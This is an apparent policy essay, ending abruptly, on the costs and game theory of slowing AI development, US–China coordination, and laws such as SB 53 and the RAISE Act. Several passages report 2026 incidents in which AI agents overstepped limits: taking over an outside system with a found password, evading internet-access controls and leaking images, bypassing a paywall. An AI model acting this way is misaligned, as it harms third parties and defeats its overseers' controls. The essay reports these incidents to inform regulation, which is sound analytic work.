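A country that slows its own AI companies bears the whole cost of the delay, but other countries can keep developing the technology. Most of the calculations so far leave this out and assume that a government's decision settles what happens.

### Paying for a benefit that everyone shares

Safety from extinction is a global public good: every country benefits, whether or not it helped to pay. Shulman and Thornley imagine a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points over a decade. They cautiously estimate that this reduction is worth $646 billion to the United States, which would therefore lose $354 billion by paying for it alone. They argue that a coalition of countries should split the cost.

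Suppose that every country values the cut in proportion to its income, and that the United States earns a quarter of the world's income. The measure is then worth:

$646 billion × 4 ≈ $2.6 trillion

If all countries paid the same proportion of their income, the American share would be $250 billion. A country with 1% of the world's income would pay $10 billion for a benefit of about $26 billion, but it would gain more by staying out if the others went ahead without it. Even the United States could stay out, because the measure would still be worth $1.9 trillion to everyone else.

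A small coalition can be harder to exploit. China earns about a sixth of the world's income, so the measure would be worth roughly $1.08 trillion to China and the United States together. That is barely enough to justify it, so the measure would end if either country left.

### When one careful country is enough

The economist Scott Barrett, in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), distinguishes global public goods that a single country can supply from those that a single country can spoil. If one country deflects an asteroid, everyone is safe. Smallpox eradication had to succeed in every country, because the virus could have spread again from the last one that had it.

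AI safety research resembles asteroid defence, since one laboratory can publish a method that every developer can use. However, developers may not use it if it makes their models slower or more expensive. Restraint in AI development is more like smallpox eradication, because if one developer loses control of a sufficiently powerful system, everyone else's caution may not help.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries aimed at human-level AI, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few such projects could reach the frontier first, because the most capable models require huge numbers of advanced chips. For now, restraint by a handful of companies and two governments would avert most of the danger. That will change if better methods reduce the number of chips needed, or if someone steals or publishes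 a dangerous model.

Shulman and Thornley add that the developers who most underestimate the danger are the most likely to release a dangerous system. If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a system safe, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is:

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

### Why rivals cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of ability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of precautions, s, between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The team with the highest ability minus precautions wins. Its AI then works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

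A team values its own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe AI at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". When e is 1, the team considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

If everyone knows everyone's ability, the best team can afford only as much caution as its lead allows, because otherwise the runner-up would take a gamble to overtake it. With a lead of Δ, its precautions are:

s = Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

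Two teams with exactly equal ability take no precautions. The table uses the paper's formulas with µ set to 2, which means a team can gain up to twice as much from ability as from dropping all precautions.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Disaster risk if nobody knows any team's ability | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
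| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The percentages mean little, since the model assumes that a team without precautions is certain to cause a disaster. The comparisons are more useful. More rivals, more enmity and more knowledge about abilities generally raise the risk. But extra teams can lower it when ability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own ability, because a weak team that takes chances is less likely to win.

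In all three cases, the teams' cuts to safety cancel out. They add danger, but the most able team wins just as it would if everyone took full precautions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model to developers who promise to share extremely large profits. Such a promise would make losing less bad and so reduce the pressure to cut safety.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have repeatedly overtaken one another in the current AI race, and none has kept a long lead. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the United States is ahead of China but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. In the model, small leads like these leave the front-runner little room for caution.

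### How rivals could slow down together

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their precautions once and can't react to one another. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead let two firms change speed at any time. They wrote the paper after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for developers to "pace the frontier".

In the model, two firms develop AI at speeds of up to 1, while safety knowledge advances at a slower, fixed rate, g. Whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety knowledge, there is some risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own AI improves and shrink at a lower rate, β, as its rival's improves. Each firm can either race at full speed or "pace", advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

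The outcome depends on the yearly risk of disaster from racing. Because that risk can rise during a race, Fudenberg and Koh use the constant risk that would cost the firms as much. They prove that:

- below (1 − g) × (α − β), racing is stable and firms that start level with safety won't pace for ever;
- between that and (1 − g) × α, either racing or pacing can be stable;
- above (1 − g) × α, pacing can be stable but a strategy of always racing can't.

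Suppose a year at full speed raises a firm's own profits by 10% and lowers its rival's by 6%, and safety advances at half the maximum speed. The lower risk threshold is then 0.5 × (10% − 6%) = 2% a year, and the upper one is 0.5 × 10% = 5%. At a yearly risk of 1%, which is below both thresholds, the firms race. If the disaster would kill everyone, that risk would cost each American $100,000 a year, valuing a life at $10 million, but the firms in the model count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if firms also cared about the harm to society.

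Faster safety research makes AI safer and also gives firms reason to pace at lower levels of risk. If safety advanced at 80% of the maximum speed, the thresholds would fall to 0.8% and 2%.

Between the two thresholds, both firms would be better off if both slowed down, but a firm that slows down alone only loses ground to its rival. Pacing can last if each firm expects that breaking away would make the other start racing immediately and keep racing from then on.

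Firms won't slow down from every starting point. If safety is already far behind, the leader keeps racing even under the pacing strategy. Otherwise, the leader has to give up its lead, holding back while the follower goes at full speed until they are level.

Secrecy makes cooperation harder, especially when the risk is barely high enough to justify restraint. In another version of the model, a firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys an AI system, so a firm that cheats can build a lead before anyone responds. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 6%, firms can sustain pacing with a detection delay of up to about nine years if the yearly risk is 3%, but only about ten months if it is 2.1%.

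The two models appear to conflict on whether rivals should know each other's abilities. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this knowledge makes rivals more reckless when the race is close, while in Fudenberg and Koh's it lets firms respond to cheating. Fudenberg and Koh's model fits the present better, because companies release new AI systems every few months and can adjust. Armstrong and colleagues' model may fit a final stage in which one short lead decides the outcome and nobody has time to react.

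### Competition law

Rival companies that agree to delay products risk prosecution and claims for triple damages, because the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

A safety motive may not protect companies from antitrust law if they agree to limit competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding. The engineers had argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the court held that they couldn't defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful.

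This suspicion is reasonable. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled the case. AI companies could likewise use a safety agreement to keep out smaller competitors. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms. In the race model, fewer rivals are better, but customers might face higher prices as a result.

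The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model need no agreement, because each slows down in its own interest after watching the other. US law generally allows companies to respond independently to a rival's behaviour, although public hints about how they would respond could look like an offer to collude. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for its view of a planned agreement, and Congress could grant an antitrust exemption. A government limit that applied equally to everyone would be simpler, but US law can't bind developers in China.

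### Checking that others keep their word

Checking compliance need not be expensive. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world, has a regular budget of a little over €400 million a year. A body for AI that cost ten times as much would still cost far less than the roughly $40 billion a year for Shulman and Thornley's package. The bigger drawback may be lost secrets, since an inspector who can judge an unreleased model may also learn things that would help a competitor copy it.

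Some violations are much easier to detect than others. A huge data centre uses too much electricity to hide easily, but a better training method may exist only in a few researchers' files. A treaty without inspections can fail badly. The Biological Weapons Convention has none, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a very large weapons programme after joining it in the 1970s.

Inspectors can also raise false alarms, which are dangerous if the penalty for cheating is a return to racing. If each quarterly inspection has a 2% chance of wrongly finding a violation, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years is:

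1 − 0.98^40 ≈ 55%

An agreement needs a way to investigate accusations before anyone retaliates. For companies, Fudenberg and Koh suggest outside evaluators who work inside the laboratories and report on progress before deployment. This would reduce how long a firm could cheat unnoticed. A rival government would have more trouble trusting such reports, especially if the evaluators came from the other country.

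### The US–China dialogue

Before a summit in September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed a system for notifying each other of national security incidents involving AI. US export controls weren't on the agenda for the AI talks, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*.

On September 25 the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a separate channel for reporting incidents. China confirmed both the next day but called them an AI dialogue and an AI channel, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports. The announcement gave no opening date for the channel and left unclear which incidents it would cover and what each side would disclose, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

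Paul Triolo, a China specialist at a consultancy, told VOA that an AI agent breaking into a website or network in either country would be a likely reason to use it. Australia has already reported such a case, saying an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. Triolo pointed out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share.

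Bessent said in a November 10 speech that he also expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. China threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

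Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on basic safety limits, but officials on both sides described something more modest. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for cooperation on AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported Bessent as saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI shouldn't take major military actions by itself. Xi and President Joe Biden made a similar statement in November 2024, agreeing that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

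By late November, neither the United States nor China had announced a limit on how fast its companies could develop AI or a way to inspect the other's laboratories. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. VOA reports that McGuire thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the two countries' relations will allow.

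### Would China slow down too?

Many American officials think that restraint would give China the lead. Bessent has warned that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins. When American technology leaders called for slower development, China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the idea as "fear-mongering", The Business Times reports.

Slowing down alone could even raise the risk of extinction. Suppose that advanced AI carries a 10% risk if the United States develops it at full speed, 5% if it goes slowly and 20% if China gets there first. If going slowly creates a probability q of China getting there first, the total risk is:

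5% × (1 − q) + 20% × q

That is below 10% only if q is less than one third. On these invented figures, a short delay by a country with a comfortable lead would reduce the risk to everyone, but a long delay in a close race would increase it. Americans may have reasons other than the risk of extinction for not wanting China to lead.

The other view is that China has its own reasons to hold back. Its people would also die in a global catastrophe. By Shulman and Thornley's method, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save about 780,000 Chinese lives in expectation, more than four times the American figure. Xi's government also highly values control, so it has little reason to want an AI that nobody can control.

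Slower American progress might slow China as well. US officials and companies accuse Chinese firms of training their models on the outputs of American ones, which Beijing denies. If the accusation is true, China's speed depends partly on having the most advanced American models to copy.

None of this shows that China would accept a limit. Xi gave up nothing by making his statements about human control, and his government may think the risk is small. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a follower has reason to stop racing only if the danger is great enough and it has caught up. For that to happen, the United States would have to accept China catching up, and Trump has made clear he doesn't want to share the American lead, according to VOA.

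Chip controls are meant to keep rivals from going ahead. In a model of an AI race, a longer lead lets the front-runner be more careful, but more enmity between rivals makes it less careful. If the controls lengthened the American lead by 20% and also raised enmity by 20%, the front-runner in the model would take the same precautions as before.

The United States could use the incident channel to learn more about China's intentions. It could report a serious incident of its own and see whether China does the same when one of its systems goes wrong. That would reveal much less than an inspection, but neither country would have to slow down first.

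## What do the proposed AI measures cost, and which have been adopted?

A government can adopt many AI safety measures without waiting for China to do the same, because they cost too little to affect the race between them. By early December 2026, California required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and a similar New York law was due to take effect in January. Companies had voluntarily accepted some costlier measures, such as letting outsiders work inside their laboratories. No government had ordered a general pause in AI development.

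Some of the pressure for stricter rules now comes from the companies. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators inside every lab, joint action by democratic governments and companies to control the pace of AI, and coordination with China while keeping the limits on chip exports. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, outlined a US law covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems), and the overall pace of frontier development. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

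### Disclosure and incident reporting

The cheapest measures require developers to publish how they assess the dangers of their models and to report serious incidents to the authorities. If this took a company fifty full-time staff at $500,000 each, it would cost $25 million a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi, so the cost would be about 0.04% of its revenue at that annual rate. For ten developers over ten years, the total would be $2.5 billion. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious inputs, the measures would justify that cost if they lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 260,000.

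Whether disclosure lowers the risk depends on what people do with the information. thezvi finds the companies' risk reports often alarming and informative, but doubts that a law could define such reports tightly enough to stop an unwilling company from gaming them. Anthropic already has its own policy, separate from the framework it wrote to comply with California's law.

California first tried to pass a much stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut their models down and hire outside auditors every year. The state could have sued them if they failed to take reasonable care and a catastrophe followed. Legislators removed a proposed state agency and the criminal penalties for false statements, but OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill. Governor Gavin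 Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that it could hold back innovation and that it singled out models for their size when a smaller one might be just as dangerous. The second objection is about effectiveness rather than economic cost, so a cheaper bill with the same size threshold wouldn't have answered it.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which keeps a size threshold but requires much less. The table compares it with the other main laws.

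| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties | Removed or softened | Argument for softening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | SB 1047's audits, shutdown duty and liability | Innovation, as in the 2024 veto |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, in effect from January 2027 | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | Maximum fines cut from $10 million ($30 million for repeat offences) to $1 million and $3 million; ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models dropped | Consistency with California |
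| EU AI Act | Partly in force | Risk assessment, testing and incident reports for the largest models; separate duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring | High-risk duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Compliance costs, technical standards not ready |

California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter. The fine would hardly deter a company that wanted to hide something serious, though the publicity might.

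Estimates of what the European duties would cost diverge widely. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that complying would cost €6,000–7,000 for an average high-risk system, plus up to €7,500 for checks. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, put the cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years. Researchers who worked on the Commission's figures disputed that estimate. These duties, now postponed, mostly concern discrimination and product safety. The rules for the largest general-purpose models, which matter more for catastrophic risk, were not postponed and have applied since August 2025.

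States have led AI regulation in the United States so far (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Illinois has its own frontier AI measure, SB 315, but Congress has not passed a comparable federal law.

### Audits and tests before release

An outside audit costs a little more than disclosure. Large American companies often pay $10 million or more a year to have their accounts audited, and an AI safety audit might cost about as much. Early versions of SB 53 required independent audits, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in September 2026, calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The accord is voluntary, and courts cannot enforce it.

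Amodei wants government agencies or licensed outsiders to test models for biological, cyber and loss-of-control dangers, and a regulator that can block a release, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Companies would also have to assess risks before training a model, before using it internally and before selling it.

Six weeks earlier, Politico had reported that Anthropic was showing Congress a weaker 37-page draft bill, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter very critical of the company. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, apparently including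 parts of SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. Two days after the first report, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would change the wording on state laws. In his November essay, Amodei says states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

The main drawback of testing before release is delay. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that doing so probably gave up much of a several-month lead. More than 80% of the company's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. If rivals catch up during a four-month delay, a model may therefore miss much of its best selling period.

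Some evidence suggests that tests change what companies do. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's own safety rules. The post cited this finding and a break-in by OpenAI's models at the AI company Hugging Face as reasons for stronger safeguards. OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). But OpenAI itself ran the tests, wrote the thresholds and chose the response. thezvi says that all the major labs already test their models and should use outside testers too, but that neither practice ensures that a bad result has consequences.

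Tests can also cause harm. During cybersecurity tests with an outside partner, somebody mistakenly left Anthropic's test environment connected to the internet. Four models reached real computer systems in sessions of 10 to 34 hours, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. One model, unable to complete its task, found a stored password and used it to take control of another organization's system. Anthropic then suspended some of its cyber evaluations. A law that required more testing without containment rules could cause more such accidents.

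### Evaluators inside the laboratory

An embedded evaluator works inside a company for weeks or months with roughly the same access as an employee. The evaluators' salaries are a small expense, and companies worry more about losing trade secrets.

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, spent August 12 to October 29 inside Anthropic. It found that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. thezvi thinks both Anthropic and OpenAI have provided less than the employee-like access they promised, because protecting their secrets makes full access expensive and annoying.

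METR's visit established a fact that regulators need and only an insider could check. It didn't measure a reduction in risk, and it would reduce risk only if someone with the authority to slow development acted on the finding. Both companies' commitments are voluntary. Amodei would require embedded evaluators and sees the White House accord as support for similar steps across the industry.

### A waiting period before a new model helps to build the next

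If a new model immediately speeds up work on its successor, each generation could arrive faster than the last, leaving people less time to examine it. Amodei therefore proposes a waiting period. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable, though safety work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

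The wait costs far less than a pause of the same length, because the lab can sell the new model and keep using the old one for research. If the new model would have made research k times as fast, the progress lost is:

days lost = waiting period × (1 − 1 ÷ k)

| Waiting period | New model makes research 20% faster | New model makes research twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 days lost | 7 days lost |
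| 60 days | 10 days lost | 30 days lost |
| 90 days | 15 days lost | 45 days lost |

The rule delays AI development only a little when AI contributes little to it, and much more when development is speeding up, which is when people most need the extra time. METR's figures don't show which column is closer to reality, because they describe the effect of all Anthropic's AI use rather than the gain from one model to the next.

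A 60-day rule could also have effects that these figures don't include. Anthropic released a major model on September 22 and two more on November 9, 48 days later. If models that advance the frontier finish training that often, a lab under a 60-day rule would always be using an outdated model for capability research. Labs might respond by training fewer, larger models, and each would then be a larger and less predictable advance.

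Nobody has tested whether waits like Anthropic's 14 days reduce risk. Safety research is hard to separate from capability research, because a method that makes a model more reliable can also make it more useful. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei's essay doesn't say anyone will check the 14 days or keep a public log of what the new model does during them. No law requires a wait, and the essay names no bill text or sponsor for one.

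### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring and to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei says that no incident caused the delay and that he will extend it if progress is unsatisfactory. According to UA.News, dozens of engineers have already moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety and related work, and more than 100 other employees are to follow.

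The company hasn't published a price for the delay, but a rough estimate is possible. Its revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter. If all later growth at that rate came six weeks late, revenue would be lower by:

1 − 1 ÷ 1.45^(6/13) ≈ 16%

That is about $2.6 billion a quarter, based on quarterly revenue of $16.8 billion. The figure is probably lower, because Anthropic continued smaller-scale research and can still improve its existing models. It could be higher if customers switched to a rival during the delay and stayed there. The public loses much less than Anthropic because other companies kept developing and selling AI. Even if every company had waited, the earlier estimates for a one-year delay imply that a six-week delay would be worthwhile if it cut a 2% extinction risk by roughly 0.02 to 0.08 percentage points.

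It is hard to say how much the delay lowers the risk. Better protection against theft matters a lot if a thief would remove a model's safeguards, but many of the 18,000 fixes could be trivial.

Anthropic had already told investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, filed on October 26, that it had put off pretraining a frontier model for more than a month. It warned that such delays could reduce revenue and leave it behind competitors. The company also wrote that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports. According to thezvi, the prospectus presents slowing down as something the whole industry would have to do together, and the 14-day wait goes slightly further than that position.

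The shares began trading on November 19, after a sale at $83 each, and briefly fell below that price the following week. On November 30, the day the essay appeared, they rose about 8% in early trading to $98.85. The rise is poor evidence that investors think delay costs nothing, because they had known about it for five weeks, and MSCI was adding the shares to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy them. Shareholders also have limited power over the company. Its founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and as a public benefit corporation it must weigh its stated purpose against profit.

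Tech Trenches objects that people outside Anthropic can't verify the delay, because they never saw the original schedule and won't see when training starts. The newsletter accepts that something probably was delayed, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Electricity records wouldn't settle the question, because the same chips can serve customers or run smaller experiments. An embedded evaluator with access to the training schedule could, which is a practical reason to combine a waiting rule with embedded evaluators.

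### A limit on superintelligence, or a pause

A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to keep building smarter AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limit would rise as confidence in safety methods grew, and companies would have to show suitable safeguards at each new level of capability.

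The statement gives no number for the limit and names no body to enforce it. OpenAI suggests that capability thresholds might use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses some gains from newer methods, such as letting a model reason step by step before it answers. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that the statement doesn't mention a role for government. Nobody can estimate the limit's cost until somebody sets it, because the cost could range from nothing for years, if the limit is high enough, to that of a pause, if it is low.

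OpenAI says it hurt its competitive position when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September. The pause followed several incidents, including one in which an agent got around OpenAI's limits on internet access and used a public chatbot, causing users' images to leak.

A general pause would deprive society of the growth and medical progress already discussed, and leave AI companies with large unpaid bills. Anthropic must pay at least $417 billion to rent chips and servers whatever happens to its business, according to Yeni Şafak, and it had about $131 billion on hand. But a company would lose fewer customers in a general pause than if it stopped alone, because no rival could offer a newer model. That protection would disappear if foreign developers carried on. Free, openly available models are about four months behind the best commercial ones, so a long pause that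 didn't cover them could destroy much of the market for existing products.

### What experts expect from "pragmatic" measures

There is very little direct evidence on how much these measures reduce the danger, so most of the argument rests on judgement. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) collected such judgements from 272 experts in 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

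Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, out of a list of 24. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that nobody adds new protections, and once assuming that governments and organizations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new measures | With "pragmatic" measures |
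|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing the wrong goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

The average severity of each risk, on a scale of 1 to 5, fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points. The chance of catastrophe stayed at 5% or more for all 24 risks and above 10% for five of them.

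"Catastrophe" here means at least a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. That threshold is much lower than in Shulman and Thornley's work, so the percentages can't be used directly in a calculation about extinction. They are probably also too high, as Saeri and colleagues partly acknowledge, because people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may worry more than other experts and have no record of accurate forecasting.

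The drop between columns is even less certain than the starting figures. The researchers deliberately didn't say which measures counted as pragmatic, so one expert may have imagined a disclosure law and another compulsory testing. They also didn't ask which measures would work, and nobody measured their effects, so the study can't show that SB 53 or an embedded evaluator lowers any risk by a particular amount.

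The experts' answers are still useful for judging low-cost measures. They expect pragmatic efforts to remove more than 40% of the danger from the most serious capabilities. As shown earlier, a $10 billion research programme would be worth its cost if it removed about 1% of the risk, even using the superforecasters' much lower estimate of that risk. A tenth of the reduction the experts expect would therefore be enough to justify a programme at that price, if the same proportional reduction applied to the worst outcomes.

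### Public support and campaign money

Most Americans say they want AI regulation. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% preferred rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. The Pew Research Center found that 58% feared government regulation wouldn't go far enough and 21% feared it would go too far.

These answers don't show that people would base their votes on the issue, and Coleman and colleagues found that Americans put several other problems ahead of preventing extinction. Legislators can support AI safety laws at little risk to their seats, but they can also weaken those laws without much protest. Support seems at least strong enough to stop an unpopular alternative. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department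 to challenge state AI laws in court instead.

Companies and investors care much more, as Wilson's theory predicts. Leading the Future, a political fund, began in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments to spend on the 2026 midterm elections. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. The fund opposes having AI laws that differ from state to state, and its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

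The effect of this money is unclear. New York's governor still signed the RAISE Act a month after the fund announced its campaign against Bores, though the final version was weaker. Brockman later signed OpenAI's call for limits on superintelligence. A company may sincerely want one national rule instead of fifty state rules, but until Congress passes one, blocking state laws leaves developers with fewer rules to follow.

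After the midterms, the balance of power in Washington is about to shift, and calls for new restrictions are growing, Lotz reports.

### The 2026 incidents

The incidents of 2026 were the first widely reported cases of AI agents breaking into real systems. They included the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's accidents during tests. NDTV also reports that Claude got past a paywall and collected voter counts from the state of Georgia without permission. The counts were public totals, so the harm was small.

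The main American laws came before these events. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. After the incidents, companies paused some training, invited evaluators in and signed the voluntary accord, but Congress hadn't passed a binding limit by early December. Europe's postponement of its duties for high-risk AI systems took effect in July, the same month as the Hugging Face break-in.

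Companies could react quickly because they controlled the systems and had their reputations to protect, while a bill takes months to pass even when it has wide support. But a company can reverse a voluntary measure as quickly as it adopted it. Amodei himself says no one should rely solely on large technology companies to regulate themselves.

### The case against stricter rules

Newsom's argument about innovation applies less to the laws that followed. SB 53 reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so most of it does not apply to start-ups. Mandatory audits, embedded evaluators and waiting periods would burden developers more. If they cost $100 million a year, that would be about 0.15% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, but 20% of the revenue of a company that had just reached the threshold.

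This is the basis for the charge of regulatory capture, in which large companies shape rules to keep out competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" through "fear-mongering". *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) found the company's worries genuine. Sincere people can still write rules that favour their employer, so the contents of a bill matter more than the motive behind it. The leaked draft, which would have replaced state rules with a very high bar for federal action, supports the charge better than the November essay does. The essay opposes weakening companies' liability for harm and says that complying with a safety law shouldn't protect them from lawsuits. A government could answer the charge by paying for audits itself or setting audit fees in proportion to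 revenue.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that officials who can switch off an AI system might abuse that power, and that Amodei says nothing about how to control them. Freedom Bunker, which reposted the criticism, is a weak source, but the concern is reasonable. It applies much more to a regulator that can block models than to one that only receives reports. Courts, published reasons and narrow legal powers would limit the abuse but slow decisions down.

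Opponents also argue that restraint would help China. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months, and says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Disclosure and audits hardly affect those leads. On the figures above, a 90-day waiting period would delay each new model by 15 to 45 days. A lab could stay ahead after one such delay, but several in a row could use up its lead if Chinese developers didn't also wait. An American rival not bound by the rule would overtake it much sooner. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and November 18, while Anthropic was delaying its next one.

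## Is it better to push for the most effective measure or for one that can pass?

Disclosure laws have passed and a general pause has not, but a pause might lower the risk far more. Campaigners with limited money and goodwill have to decide which to push for. A simple way to compare two proposals is to multiply the cut in risk each would bring by its chance of adoption:

strong measure: 1 point × 5% = 0.05 points

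weaker measure: 0.2 points × 60% = 0.12 points

On these invented figures, the weaker measure is worth more than twice as much as the strong one, which would need a 12% chance of adoption to match it.

Economic cost can strengthen the case for the weaker measure. At Shulman and Thornley's cautious valuation, a one-percentage-point cut in risk is worth about $6.5 trillion to the United States, and a 0.2-point cut about $1.3 trillion. If the strong measure cost $5 trillion and the weaker one $100 billion, their net gains would be about $1.5 trillion and $1.2 trillion. The weaker measure would then be nearly as good even if both were certain to pass.

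### When the simple calculation misleads

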